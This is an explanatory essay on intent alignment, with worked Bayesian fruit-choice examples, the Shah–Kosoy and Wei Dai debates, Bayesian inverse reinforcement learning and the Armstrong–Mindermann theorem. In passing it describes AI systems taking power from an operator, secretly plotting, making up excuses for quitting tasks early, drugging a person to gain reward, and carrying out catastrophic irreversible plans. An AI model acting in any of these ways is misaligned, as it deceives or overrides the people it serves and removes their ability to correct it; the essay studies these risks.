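# The role of priors in guarantees for alignment methods that learn human intent

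## Basic ideas: intent alignment, priors and guarantees

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Nobody can write down in advance everything a person cares about, so many proposals have the system learn what its operator wants from the operator's choices, instructions or corrections. Before it sees any data, the system treats some possibilities as more likely than others. These starting probabilities, called its prior, affect what it concludes and therefore what it does. Researchers have proved theorems that limit how badly some of these methods can perform. The theorems depend on assumptions about the prior, which are sometimes left unstated.

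### Trying and succeeding

In April 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, proposed calling an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Other people were already using "alignment" for a wider set of problems, including helping people understand their own values. Christiano later used the name "intent alignment" for his narrower notion, as in an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP (2021). His stereotypical example of misalignment is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

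The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A human assistant who is honestly doing their best may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI can make moral errors, and can even build a second, unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Researchers disagree about whether a property that permits such errors is enough for safety.

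In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, and he explains why with a distinction from philosophy. On the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "as described"), which is the one he intends, A is trying to do "what H wants" but is mistaken about what that is. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), A would have to be pursuing what H in fact wants, which is oranges, and A isn't. A machine can also satisfy the *de re* reading but not the *de dicto* one. If it buys oranges because its training rewarded it for buying oranges, it gets H the right fruit without trying to do what H wants.

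An aligned AI would consider asking H. But whether to ask depends on A's beliefs about how much the choice matters to H, how likely A is to be wrong, and how annoying the question would be, and A can be wrong about these too.

Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. "What H wants" is vague, and "trying" is nearly as vague when applied to a machine. A system may not be trying to achieve what its training optimized it for, so the training objective can't define "trying". For example, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to maximize their number of descendants.

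Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction. It separates misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the system doesn't know it is causing harm. Its example of a mistake is a system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, without having been told where the user is. But the plan defines "knowingly" broadly, to include harm from any factor inside the system or its training process that the designers would not endorse. Such factors include false beliefs that come from inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A bad prior therefore seems to count as misalignment under this definition, whereas under Christiano's it is an honest error.

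### A prior at work

In a numerical version of the fruit example, the system considers two hypotheses, that H prefers apples and that H prefers oranges. Each corresponds to a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The first gives apples one point and oranges zero, and the second does the reverse. Because the system can observe only what H does, it also needs a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Suppose the model assumes that people take the fruit they prefer 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. One morning H takes an orange.

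Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior. P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if h is true, comes from the human model. P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, summed over the hypotheses. The result, P(h | e), is the posterior.

Suppose the system starts with a 90% prior that H prefers apples. The apple hypothesis gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the orange hypothesis gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the posterior for apples is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the system buys apples. A second system starts with a 50% prior, so its posterior for apples is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and it buys oranges. Both systems used the same evidence and the same human model, and both are intent-aligned in Christiano's sense.

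| Prior for "prefers apples" | After one orange | After two oranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Data can correct a poor prior. Each orange H takes divides the odds on apples by four (0.8 / 0.2), so the system that starts at 90% on apples favors oranges after the second orange, and one that starts at 99.9% does so after the fifth. But if the prior on apples is exactly 1, the orange hypothesis starts at zero and stays there however many oranges H takes, because zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

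The human model matters just as much. If people took their preferred fruit only half the time under the model, choosing the orange would give no information about which fruit the person prefers, and if they did so 20% of the time, it would be evidence that the person prefers apples.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The hypotheses with a prior above zero make up the learner's hypothesis class. The setting is realizable if this class contains the truth, as most theory assumes, and misspecified otherwise.

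Suppose H actually wants pears. There are none in the bowl, so H tosses a coin each morning and takes an apple or an orange. The class has no hypothesis for this. Each apple multiplies the odds on apples by four and each orange divides them by four, so the odds rise and fall at random. Given enough mornings, the system will become almost certain of apples, later almost certain of oranges, and keep alternating forever without ever buying a pear.

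*Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this endless oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability. The list also includes badly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of latent variables, quantities that a learner infers but never observes. The last problem is the worrying one for a system that learns what people want, because what a person wants is a latent variable.

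A Bayesian learner has a guarantee on its predictions even under misspecification, when every hypothesis in its class is false. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log(1/w), however long the record of evidence gets. This is because the probability the learner assigns to the whole record is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that hypothesis assigns to the record. Taking logarithms gives the bound. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is about ten bits in total.

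The bound just described covers only predictions, and an AI system also acts. The same essay discusses AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that reasons with a prior over all computer programs. The bound holds for AIXI's predictions, but the known results on how well it acts all needed some form of realizability as an extra assumption.

That assumption may not hold. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) dispute the traditional picture of an agent separate from its environment. A real agent is part of the world, and it can't hold an exact model of something that contains it. A model of H has much the same problem, because a few lines of probability can't describe a person exactly. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy said that theorists had not studied the misspecified case much for reinforcement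 learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards.

### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a theorem that bounds how badly a system can do, given certain assumptions. One standard guarantee covers a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a finite class of classification rules. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that the learner's expected error rate then exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With a thousand rules and a thousand examples, this bound is about 6 percentage points. Increasing the number of rules to a million raises it only to about 8.

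The bound holds whatever the source is, but it only compares the learner with the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 45% of the time, the learner is useless even though the theorem still holds.

For systems that act, theorists usually bound regret, the value lost compared with the best policy available to someone who knew the truth. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds (2023)* compares two common kinds of regret bound for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. A worst-case guarantee bounds the regret for every possible truth, while a Bayesian guarantee bounds the average regret when the truth is drawn from a prior that the learner knows.

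The fruit example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the system watches H take one piece of fruit and then buys one, with a regret of 1 for the wrong fruit and 0 for the right one. The system with the 0.9 prior always buys apples, because seeing H take one orange isn't enough to outweigh the prior. Its regret is 0 if H prefers apples and 1 if H prefers oranges, which averages to 0.1 over its own prior. The system with the even prior buys whatever H took and has an expected regret of 0.2 whichever fruit H prefers. So the first system's regret is half the second's when averaged over the 0.9 prior, but five times as high in the worst case.

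The first system's figure of 0.1 is a simple example of a subjective regret bound, which bounds expected regret when the truth is drawn from the assumed prior. The figure is correct, but it does not guarantee low regret if H likes oranges.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning (2023)* connects the two kinds of guarantee by proving that, for a finite set of possible truths, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable average regret under the least favourable prior. In the fruit problem, both regrets are 0.2, and the even prior is a least favourable prior, though not necessarily the only one.

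*Bandit Convex Optimisation (2024)* points out that a method that achieves small average regret for any given prior, by adapting to that prior, does not by itself give a method for the worst case. For example, under a prior of 0.8 for apples, always buying apples and copying H's choice both have an average regret of 0.2, but the worst-case regret is 1 for always buying apples and 0.2 for copying H.

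### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, rule out a learner that does well in every possible world without relying on a prior that could be wrong.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the no-free-lunch theorems with an example about breakfast. Each morning you predict, from the previous mornings alone, whether your oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule, sensible or perverse, does as well as a coin toss.

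Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. But this average gives every history the same weight, which is itself a peculiar prior, because under it the past is no evidence about the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning (2011)* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform prior, it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this choice of weights, and they seem right.

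A weaker statement holds without the uniform prior. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where a different rule does well. Every such rule therefore has a bias towards some worlds, even if nobody has stated it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems? (2020)* makes this precise: a learner's performance depends on how well its bias matches the distribution of problems it meets. Even the routine practice of choosing the method that best predicts held-out data amounts to favouring some prior that is very hard to express mathematically.

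Sterkenburg and Grünwald think guarantees have value despite this. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is the user's stated assumption about the world (for a Bayesian learner, the prior and the hypotheses it covers). A theorem can show that an algorithm does well relative to the model it receives, which is a reason to prefer it to another algorithm with the same model. The theorem can't justify the model itself; that takes an earlier inference with its own assumptions.

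A system that learns what people want uses a model that includes a prior over preferences and an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, and a person has to live with the result. This raises three questions. Is trying to do what the operator wants enough for safety, when an honest mistake can do so much damage? How much of each guarantee comes from the method, and how much from the assumed prior? Can anyone obtain a prior good enough to rely on?

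## Is an AI that tries to do what we want thereby safe?

An AI system can't be safe in the sense of never harming anyone. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues that every action affects many later events, some for the worse, so a system held to that standard might not be able to act at all. A safe system may still cause minor inconvenience, or pick the mildest of several harmful options. The dispute about intent alignment concerns much larger harms, such as human extinction. Christiano accepts that an AI aligned by his definition could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and he thinks any sensible definition of alignment will leave that possibility open. So the disagreement is mainly over how likely such a mistake is.

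### The case for good motives

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, defended Christiano's definition by comparing two ways of dividing the work. In the more familiar way, which Shah calls the definition-optimization split, developers define the behavior they want, for instance by writing a reward function, and then build a system that optimizes for it. Christiano's definition suggests a split between motivation and competence instead. Developers first get the system to try to do what people want, and then make it good at doing so.

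Shah thinks a system that optimizes a definition of what we want is fragile, because a powerful optimizer can produce terrible results if the definition is even slightly wrong. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a reward function covers everything a person cares about except clean air, the optimizer will give up all the clean air for a tiny gain in anything else. Shah expects less severe failures from a system that is motivated to help. If it lacks knowledge, it will mostly make small mistakes. If its motives are slightly wrong, it might still help people correct them, though he admits that this depends on what "slightly wrong" means for a motive.

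He also uses people as an example. He can easily imagine someone sincerely trying to help him, but he can't imagine anyone who could work out the best possible behavior for his goals, or carry it out. So at least some minds already have good motives, whereas nobody has solved either half of the other way of dividing the problem.

The claim about extinction also assumes that a well-motivated AI, even if it doesn't know our values at the start, will realize that it doesn't know them, that it should help people work them out, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Shah thinks it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to realize all this. If so, its ignorance would do limited damage, because it would avoid the actions where ignorance does the most harm.

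Shah also lists weaknesses: the split is informal, and researchers had done little work with it when he wrote. Many researchers would also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like an optimizer with fixed goals, which would bring the old problems back, though Shah doesn't find that argument convincing.

Shah uses an example to argue for settling for an approach that leaves some risk. Someone tosses a fair coin 21 times out of your sight, and you have to say whether heads came up more often than tails. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss with a probability of 1%. Machine B makes no errors, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. You would be right about 97% of the time with machine A, but only 75% of the time if you bet on machine B, because half the time you would have to guess without a machine.

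The example assumes that an easier machine exists. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and Shah's main opponent on this question, doubted it. She listed 14 features of her own proposal, in which an AI learns what a user wants by asking questions, including the ability to cope with inconsistent answers and changing preferences. She couldn't tell which features intent alignment would let her omit. Shah replied that some were just ways of implementing a feature, and that an intent-aligned system should have nearly all the others he recognized. He seems to expect one good motive to produce behavior that Kosoy would design and verify piece by piece.

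### Uneven competence

In a review of Christiano's post, Kosoy argued that good motives don't remove most of the danger. The view that they do is easiest to accept if competence runs along a single scale. A well-meaning system below the human level would then make clumsy mistakes that people could catch, and one above it would make fewer and smaller mistakes than people do, so neither sounds like a threat to humanity.

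But a system may be superb at planning and poor at judging what its operator wants or what situation it is in. Kosoy argues that such a system's well-meant mistakes can be sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user. For example, if a gardener wrongly believes that you want your garden cleared, you can stop him after a few plants if he is clumsy, but he will finish before you get home if he has a fleet of machines and is good at anticipating obstacles.

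The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject the single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. That supports Kosoy's premise, but it doesn't show that AI will be weak at judging people and situations.

Shah agreed that a well-meaning AI could in theory carry out a catastrophic plan, but said this would be quite surprising, especially if developers were specifically trying to train corrigible systems, which are disposed to accept correction and shutdown. A system that takes an irreversible action it can predict the user would forbid isn't corrigible, and Shah thinks it would be hard to call it intent-aligned.

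Kosoy replied that the system may fail to predict the refusal, perhaps because it has come to believe it is in a simulation where the user would agree. Or the user may really agree, because someone has manipulated them. She also said that Shah had conceded her point, because if safety also requires corrigibility, intent alignment isn't sufficient.

Christiano's own use of the terms supports her on this. He describes an AI that effectively optimizes his long-term values and would probably take power from him in the short term, to expand faster and protect him. He calls it aligned but not corrigible. His intuition is that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. So part of Shah's defense relies on corrigibility, which is a stronger property than alignment as Christiano defined it. In practice this may matter less than it seems, since a developer who wants alignment can aim for corrigibility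 too.

Whether mistakes turn into elaborate plans is partly an empirical question. To carry out a plan based on a false belief, a system has to keep making the same error over many steps. Researchers at Anthropic studied how coherent models' errors are, meaning how consistent they are across attempts. Raising a model's reasoning budget made its errors only modestly more coherent, while combining several of its answers reduced the variation. The researchers argue that large language models are not naturally optimizers and have to be trained to act like them. Scattered errors are less likely to add up to a catastrophic plan. But developers want systems that can pursue long tasks reliably, and training for that could also make the errors more consistent.

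### Where an honest mistake ends

Kosoy also doubts that the idea of an honest mistake is clear enough to use. Her example is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behavior. Suppose an AI uses this method with assumptions about human behavior so poor that it infers and pursues an entirely wrong reward function. She asks whether the AI is still trying to do what the user wants and, if it is, how being wrong about what the user wants differs from optimizing something unrelated.

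In the fruit example, suppose the designers get the human model backwards, so that the system assumes people take the fruit they prefer only 20% of the time. H loves oranges and takes one five mornings in a row. Each orange multiplies the odds that H prefers apples by four. A system that started with even odds now treats "prefers apples" as 1,024 times as likely as "prefers oranges", so it buys apples.

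A program with the fixed goal of buying apples would have done the same. The only difference is that the learner would have bought oranges if H had kept taking apples. The learner's behavior does depend on what H wants, but in the wrong direction. Its designers may have labeled the quantity it maximizes "what H wants", but that doesn't settle whether it is trying to do what H wants.

Shah replied to Kosoy that the system she described is not intent-aligned, and even more clearly not corrigible, though he could see the fuzziness. He thinks the answer will usually be fairly clear given full information about a system. He agreed that a single action can't settle the question and suggested that the answer could depend on what the system would do in other situations. Kosoy objected that intent alignment then depends on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah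 accepted this, but said an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

Shah's view is hard to reconcile with Christiano's. Christiano counts an AI as aligned even if it mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, while Shah says that an AI with an entirely wrong reward function isn't aligned. Neither gives a rule for when a mistake about what someone wants makes an AI misaligned.

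Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pressed Christiano on the same point. He imagined an AI whose hand-written rule for inferring the user's wishes generally works well but misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a simulation. He supposed that Christiano would call this AI aligned, and asked how severe an error would have to be before Christiano no longer did. Christiano replied that an AI can make the moral error of overlooking the problem with mindcrime and still be aligned. He said that an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it knows that people don't want to die, which is why it keeps the plot secret.

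What an AI knows and whether it conceals anything distinguish the extreme cases, but both are hard to observe in real systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on its author's work with two of Anthropic's Claude models, describes AIs that make up nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task is done. The author finds it hard to tell whether an AI believes its excuses. Believing them would suggest incompetence and not believing them would suggest deception, but the user sees the same message either way.

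The unclear boundary also affects any guarantee. If a system with a bad enough human model isn't trying to do what H wants, nobody can establish intent alignment first and check the human model later. Kosoy grants that intent alignment works with the right prior, but the case for safety then has to include the prior.

### Changing the values it is trying to serve

Wei Dai considers Shah's split useful, but he objects that it moves some crucial and urgent problems into the competence half, where they look less important. One is helping people understand their own values. He agrees that an AI could easily realize it should help, but actually helping is much harder, and a failed attempt could change those values.

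Machine learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Wei Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. An aligned AI might give people power faster than they develop morally. It might invent products far more addictive than video games or social media. While trying to improve the world, it could find options that appeal to people only because they exploit a flaw in human judgment. Or it might answer a moral question with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. The operator may approve of every step in cases like these, so having the AI ask for permission doesn't help much.

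Wei Dai compared a human being to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system can't safely ask a person about just any action it is considering. It has to break the decision into smaller questions that a person can handle, which takes competence to do well. Shah replied that people wouldn't have to give the right answer about every possible action. They could gradually widen the range of things an AI does, and deliberate at length before approving anything with a large impact.

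Christiano called the corruption of values a real problem but separate from alignment, and he explained his priorities with some quick guesses. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those cases. That is an expected loss of about 0.3% of the future's value per year. He guessed that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He conceded that it had been wrong to use a definition to suggest which problems matter most.

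Shah expected solutions to come mostly from influencing people and institutions, and he was weakly optimistic that humanity would coordinate. Wei Dai asked why people couldn't also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, while norms for using advanced AI were still open. He added that people find it easier to accept limits on their future selves. Wei Dai pointed out that people could once have said the same about developing AI. That seems a strong reply, since coordination did not stop AI development.

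He also disputed the idea that an AI can avoid irreversible actions while it learns. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can undo its effect on the things they value, so the AI already needs some idea of what those things are. If it is choosing among a few similar sets of values, it can avoid whatever would cause a permanent loss under any of them. If its prior is spread over very different values, almost every action causes a permanent loss under at least one of them. Wei Dai's example is a negative utilitarian, someone whose moral aim is to reduce suffering, who might want to put all available resources into preventing space colonization and would see resources spent on anything else as permanently lost.

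Alex Turner, a researcher who works on measuring AI side effects, replied that a system can recognize a large impact without knowing anyone's true values. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the system could achieve various other goals. Burning down a factory, for instance, changes the system's ability to achieve many goals. Turner said that even random or very simple goals produced the desired behavior in experiments he had not yet published. He expected any remaining losses to be mostly negligible, because they would come from continuing with the status quo or from objectively mild actions. This is a good answer for fires and explosions, but it wouldn't satisfy Wei Dai's negative utilitarian, who considers continuing with the status quo disastrous.

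### A well-meaning imitation and an unsafe oracle

Another of Wei Dai's cases doesn't fit neatly into either half of Shah's split. Suppose developers build a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. That seems to solve the motivation problem, but the imitation is no more capable than the person. To make it more capable, the developers connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a dangerous question. In answering it, the oracle starts to optimize for something harmful and destroys the world.

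Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor predicted the result. Wei Dai pointed out that once the oracle started its harmful work, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah then said that the combined system has no single motivation and that he wouldn't apply the split between competence and motivation to it, although if he had to choose, he would call it a failure of motivation. But Christiano's research relied on a similar arrangement called HCH, an idealized scheme in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If the split doesn't apply to systems with many parts, it may not apply to the systems Christiano hoped to build.

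Christiano said that an oracle is not aligned when it receives questions that lead it to optimize for something harmful, and that the combined system of human and oracle is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Shah largely agreed. On this view, a system can be intent-aligned in one situation and not in another, so anyone who claims that a system is aligned has to say which situations the claim covers.

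Wei Dai thinks the definition-optimization split handles this better. Developers could plug a correct definition of what people want into increasingly powerful optimizers, and after a failure they could tell whether the definition or the optimization was at fault. Christiano replied that the AI systems people are likely to build don't fit that framework either.

### What the definition leaves out on purpose

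Intent alignment is a relation between a system and its operator, and Christiano deliberately left several other problems out of it, including misuse. If Alice stands to gain by manipulating Bob, an AI aligned with Alice won't stop her from using it to do so. If an operator wants to build a weapon, an AI aligned with that operator will try to help.

The definition also doesn't resolve conflicts between operators. Two perfectly aligned systems can serve people who are at war with each other. Christiano expects AI to shift power towards small groups with large resources, which would make it easier for one of them to destroy the world. He also worries that AI could make social control and manipulation easier. He treats all of these as important problems that need different solutions.

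The definition also doesn't settle which goals are good. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes several things that alignment with even one person could mean. An AI asked for coffee could follow the literal command, make the coffee the way the person likes it, suggest tea because coffee would be unhealthy, or act in the person's best interests whatever they asked for. Christiano intends "what H wants" in an idealized sense that is broader than the literal command, so an assistant makes a mistake if it fails to mention something that would completely change H's mind.

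Wei Dai asked what follows if some values are correct regardless of what anyone prefers. In that case, H might ask for help working out their true values using a method that reliably leads to the wrong ones. An AI that only checked whether H really wanted to use that method would go ahead, but one that understood the philosophy might warn H or refuse. Christiano doubted that this should much change how people build AI, because H's idealized wishes would probably include getting the answer right.

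## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method in Kosoy's example, infers a reward function from a person's behavior. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published a Bayesian version in 2007. It requires an explicit prior and an explicit human model, which makes it easier to see how much each contributes to the inferred reward function.

### From choices to a posterior

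The method describes a person's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. The reward function is unknown, so the system starts with a prior over possible reward functions. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta distributions among the options. Even a uniform prior covers only the reward functions that the designers thought to describe. If they write the reward for a car journey as a weighted sum of speed and comfort, the prior gives zero probability to a passenger who cares about the scenery.

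The system also needs a human model. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, under the reward function R, if the person takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes each later step count for less. The denominator sums over all available actions b. β describes how reliably the person picks better actions. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best action. In the fruit example, where the preferred fruit is worth one point and the other zero, taking the preferred fruit 80% of the time corresponds to a β of ln 4, or about 1.39.

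Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theoretical result that this formula describes the best behavior for someone who starts out indifferent between actions and can spend only limited effort on finding out which are good. But the formula treats mistakes as noise, while people also repeat the same mistakes. Designers can use a different model of the human if they have one. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this changes only the likelihood, not the rest of the method.

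By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of each choice in the record D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), Ramachandran and Amir showed that optimizing the average reward function under this posterior minimizes the expected loss. The guarantee is subjective because the expectation uses the system's own posterior, so it is only as good as the prior and the model of the human.

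The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to solve a whole planning problem to find Q for every candidate reward function. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by using rankings of recorded attempts at a task. In their human model, a person is more likely to rank one recording above another if its total reward is higher, so the system only has to add up rewards. Their system drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop, and it learned to play Atari games without access to the score.

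### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Suppose the Boltzmann model is exactly right and the system has watched someone forever. It still can't work out a unique reward function.

For example, H walks to a bus stop each morning and takes the bus to work. One reward function gives H a point for arriving at work. Another gives a point for reaching the bus stop, takes it away if H walks home again, and gives nothing for arriving at work. If there is no discounting and every day's travel ends at home or at work, every route earns the same total reward under both. H would therefore behave the same way under either, and no record of H's mornings is evidence for one over the other.

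The general form of this change is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the example, Φ is 1 at the bus stop and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior alone identifies a reward function only up to such a change. A better estimator can't resolve this, because the data have the same distribution under both reward functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

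This does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, because both reward functions rank all policies (rules for what to do in each state) in the same order. But if the bus company cancels the route, a system that learned to value reaching the bus stop will still go there. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that none of the standard human models guarantees the right behavior after the environment or the discount factor changes arbitrarily.

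One remedy is to watch H in different surroundings, such as on a day with no buses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review covering both economics and machine learning, reports a proof that what a system learns will transfer if the environments differ enough, even if they don't reveal the full reward function.

The alternative is to add an assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization constraint to pick one reward function from each set that behavior can't distinguish. This makes the result unique, but doesn't show that it matches what the person wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers priors that favor sparse reward functions, in which most entries are zero. A sparse prior would give the right answer in the bus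 example, because rewarding arrival at work takes one nonzero entry and the other reward function takes two. It would fail for someone whose true reward function isn't sparse.

### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

All of this assumed a known model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without one. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a lack of data can't be the problem.

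Every reward function then fits the behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and still produce the observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

The fruit example shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose H takes an orange on 80% of mornings and the system considers four explanations.

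| Explanation | Chance of an orange | Prior | After 10 mornings (8 oranges) | After 1,000 mornings (800 oranges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H likes apples and usually takes the fruit H likes | 20% | 0.45 | 0.0002 | about 0 |
| H likes oranges and usually takes the fruit H likes | 80% | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| H likes apples but usually takes the fruit H dislikes | 80% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| H doesn't care and usually takes oranges out of habit | 80% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

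The data soon rule out the possibility that H likes apples and chooses sensibly. Each choice is equally probable under the other three explanations, so their odds stay at 9 to 1 to 1 and the system buys oranges. If the prior had instead put 0.45 on the perverse apple lover and 0.05 on the sensible orange lover, the system would buy apples, no matter how many mornings it observed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse apple lover, though few people would take that explanation seriously. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them both. With a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, that program produces the person's behavior. So no pair that fits the person's behavior can be much simpler than the behavior.

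Other short instructions also turn the behavior back into a planner and a reward function, but the resulting pairs are useless. One pair has a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a planner that picks the largest immediate reward and a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. A third has a planner that picks the smallest immediate reward and a reward function that takes away a point for whatever the person does. All of these are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs in the true pair also takes only a short instruction, so an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the true pair.

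An AI that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to help with anything. If its reward function gave a point for whatever H does, it would try to keep H acting exactly as before, mistakes included. If it adopted the opposite of H's reward function, it would work against H.

How serious this is depends on how many bits the reversal adds. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a reversal that adds ten bits gives the true pair about a thousand times the weight of the reversed one. That would be enough for most purposes, but nothing in the argument guarantees that the true pair is shorter. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol.

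They also conjecture that the true pair is far more complex than the useless ones. If the gap were just 100 bits, a simplicity prior would favor the useless pairs by about 10³⁰ to one. They don't prove the conjecture, but their reasons are plausible. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the sizes of thousands of such effects. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people in different cultures disagree about that, and individuals change their minds.

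The simplicity prior still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, since one can mix the useless pairs to meet that condition.

Even a small prior weight on a strange hypothesis can matter if the AI can influence the person, H. Suppose the AI can drug H so that H pursues a goal the AI chooses, and it assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the drugged H really wants that goal. H normally gets 0.1 points a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but the AI can choose a goal so easy that the drugged H gets a full point. The AI's expected reward is then higher if it drugs H, as long as the drugging lowers H's ordinary reward by less than about 9%. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism comes from Armstrong and Mindermann. They add that an AI with the right reward function may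 also gain by taking over the choices of someone who makes mistakes.

### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for learning what people want, but they think designers have to add normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. In the fruit example, it would be enough to assume that people usually take what they like, a very weak assumption that hardly anyone would object to. It is harder to find assumptions that also handle addiction, procrastination and self-deception, where people disagree about what someone really wants.

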